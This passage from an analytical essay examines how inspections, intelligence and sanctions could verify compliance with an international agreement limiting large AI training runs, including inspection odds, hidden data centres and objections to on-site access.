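The games assume that the inspector knows which facilities to visit, but an operator may build a data centre without declaring it. The draft agreement allows up to 20 inspections of suspected sites a year in each country. Suppose there are 30 suspicious buildings, one of which holds a 33-day run. If the inspectors chose buildings and dates at random, they would have at most a 6 per cent chance of entering the right building in time, and the sanction would have to exceed 15 times the gain to deter the violation. Inspectors therefore need evidence to decide which undeclared sites to visit, and the draft agreement requires such evidence. The Executive Council must also approve each visit by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory.

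Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s but may find it quite difficult to locate groups of fewer than 100. A hidden site with 10,000 would need most of a year for 10^26 operations but only about three days to reach the legal limit of 10^24. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for such sites with satellite images, including infrared ones, and documents from suppliers. It also suggests checking building designs, as the IAEA does, which could reveal hidden rooms in declared data centres. Whistleblowers and records of who has owned each chip may still expose an operator who spreads the work over many small sites.

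An operator could also start the same 33-day run at two data centres at once. If each has its own four hidden inspections, and discovering one run does not help inspectors reach the other in time, the chance that at least one run succeeds rises from 67 to 89 per cent. The chance that inspectors catch at least one also rises, from 33 to 55 per cent. A second run therefore helps an operator who wants a model whatever the sanction, but hurts one who fears the sanction.

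Several owners might instead each contribute a few chips to a single run. Shavit proposes treating all the owners as one large owner and sampling from their combined stock, which takes many more inspections and is probably feasible only for the largest runs.

The inspector may also be wrong about the critical time. The schedule in the critical-time game allows inspections only at the end of each 33-day period. If the run actually takes 11 days, an operator who knows the schedule can safely start just after one possible date and finish 22 days before the next. The inspector can prevent this by drawing four dates independently from the whole year. The chance of timely detection is then 29 per cent for a 33-day run and 10 per cent for an 11-day run, close to the best possible 33 and 11 per cent. An inspector who does not know how fast the operator can train should therefore accept the slightly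 lower chance of detection.

Governments may also fail to impose sanctions after a timely discovery, which is then no better for deterrence than a missed violation. If they act on only half of timely discoveries, the inspectorate needs seven inspections instead of four to deter the 33-day run with S/G = 3. If they act on fewer than 28 per cent, no schedule deters it, even one with an inspection in every period.

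In Gan's model, the sanction is that the other country ends the pause and restarts its own development. In one case Gan considers, a renewed race at the start of the pause would carry an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. The leading country would then rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat does not deter the other country. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race less dangerous. By month 10.4, however, the monitoring needed to deter violations costs more than both countries will pay.

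### Objections to frequent visits

Governments and companies have good reasons to keep inspectors out. A data centre may hold model weights, customers' records or military work, and under an agreement between rivals some of the inspectors would come from the other side. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War. The agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites, overflights, seismographs and intelligence. The paper recommends inspecting only the largest clusters and designing the inspections to protect trade secrets.

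Scher and colleagues would let inspectors examine the data and code of a monitored run under supervision, but not take any data or storage devices out of the building. Shavit's hashes let inspectors check a run without taking the model. If an operator does not want foreign inspectors in its data centre, Shavit suggests removing the parts that store data from the sampled chips and moving the chips to a neutral site. This keeps inspectors out of the data centre, but transport takes days, which leaves less time to stop a run.

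Secrecy also limits the available tools. If a data centre has no connection to the outside world, its chips cannot send their hashes to a server and must store them until an inspector comes. Such data centres may therefore need the most frequent inspections, although their operators may be the least willing to admit inspectors.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could verify agreements on AI. The researchers' institute, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the ideal as proof of compliance that keeps both sides' most important secrets secure. Harack and colleagues expect that near-term research and government action can reduce the costs of verification and the security concerns it raises.

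Supporters of constant monitoring also cite precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could monitor the gates of former missile plants for thirteen years. They could weigh departing vehicles and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the plants. Scher and colleagues think similar monitoring from outside a data centre would give some clues, such as the centre's power use and heat, but not enough assurance on its own.

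A more basic objection is that the transparency needed to check compliance can threaten a state's security. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that this is why arms control is rare. Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, so it does not include this danger. For AI, a rival could learn from the register of chips where to strike. Scher and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a state that knows others could disable its data centres has less reason to cheat, but a government that fears an attack may disagree.

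Scher and colleagues would accept more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites such as military data centres, though they concede that unequal rules may look unfair. Lighter checks would probably miss more banned runs. If an inspection at a military site missed half of banned runs instead of one in ten, deterring a 33-day run there with S/G = 3 would take six hidden inspections a year instead of four.
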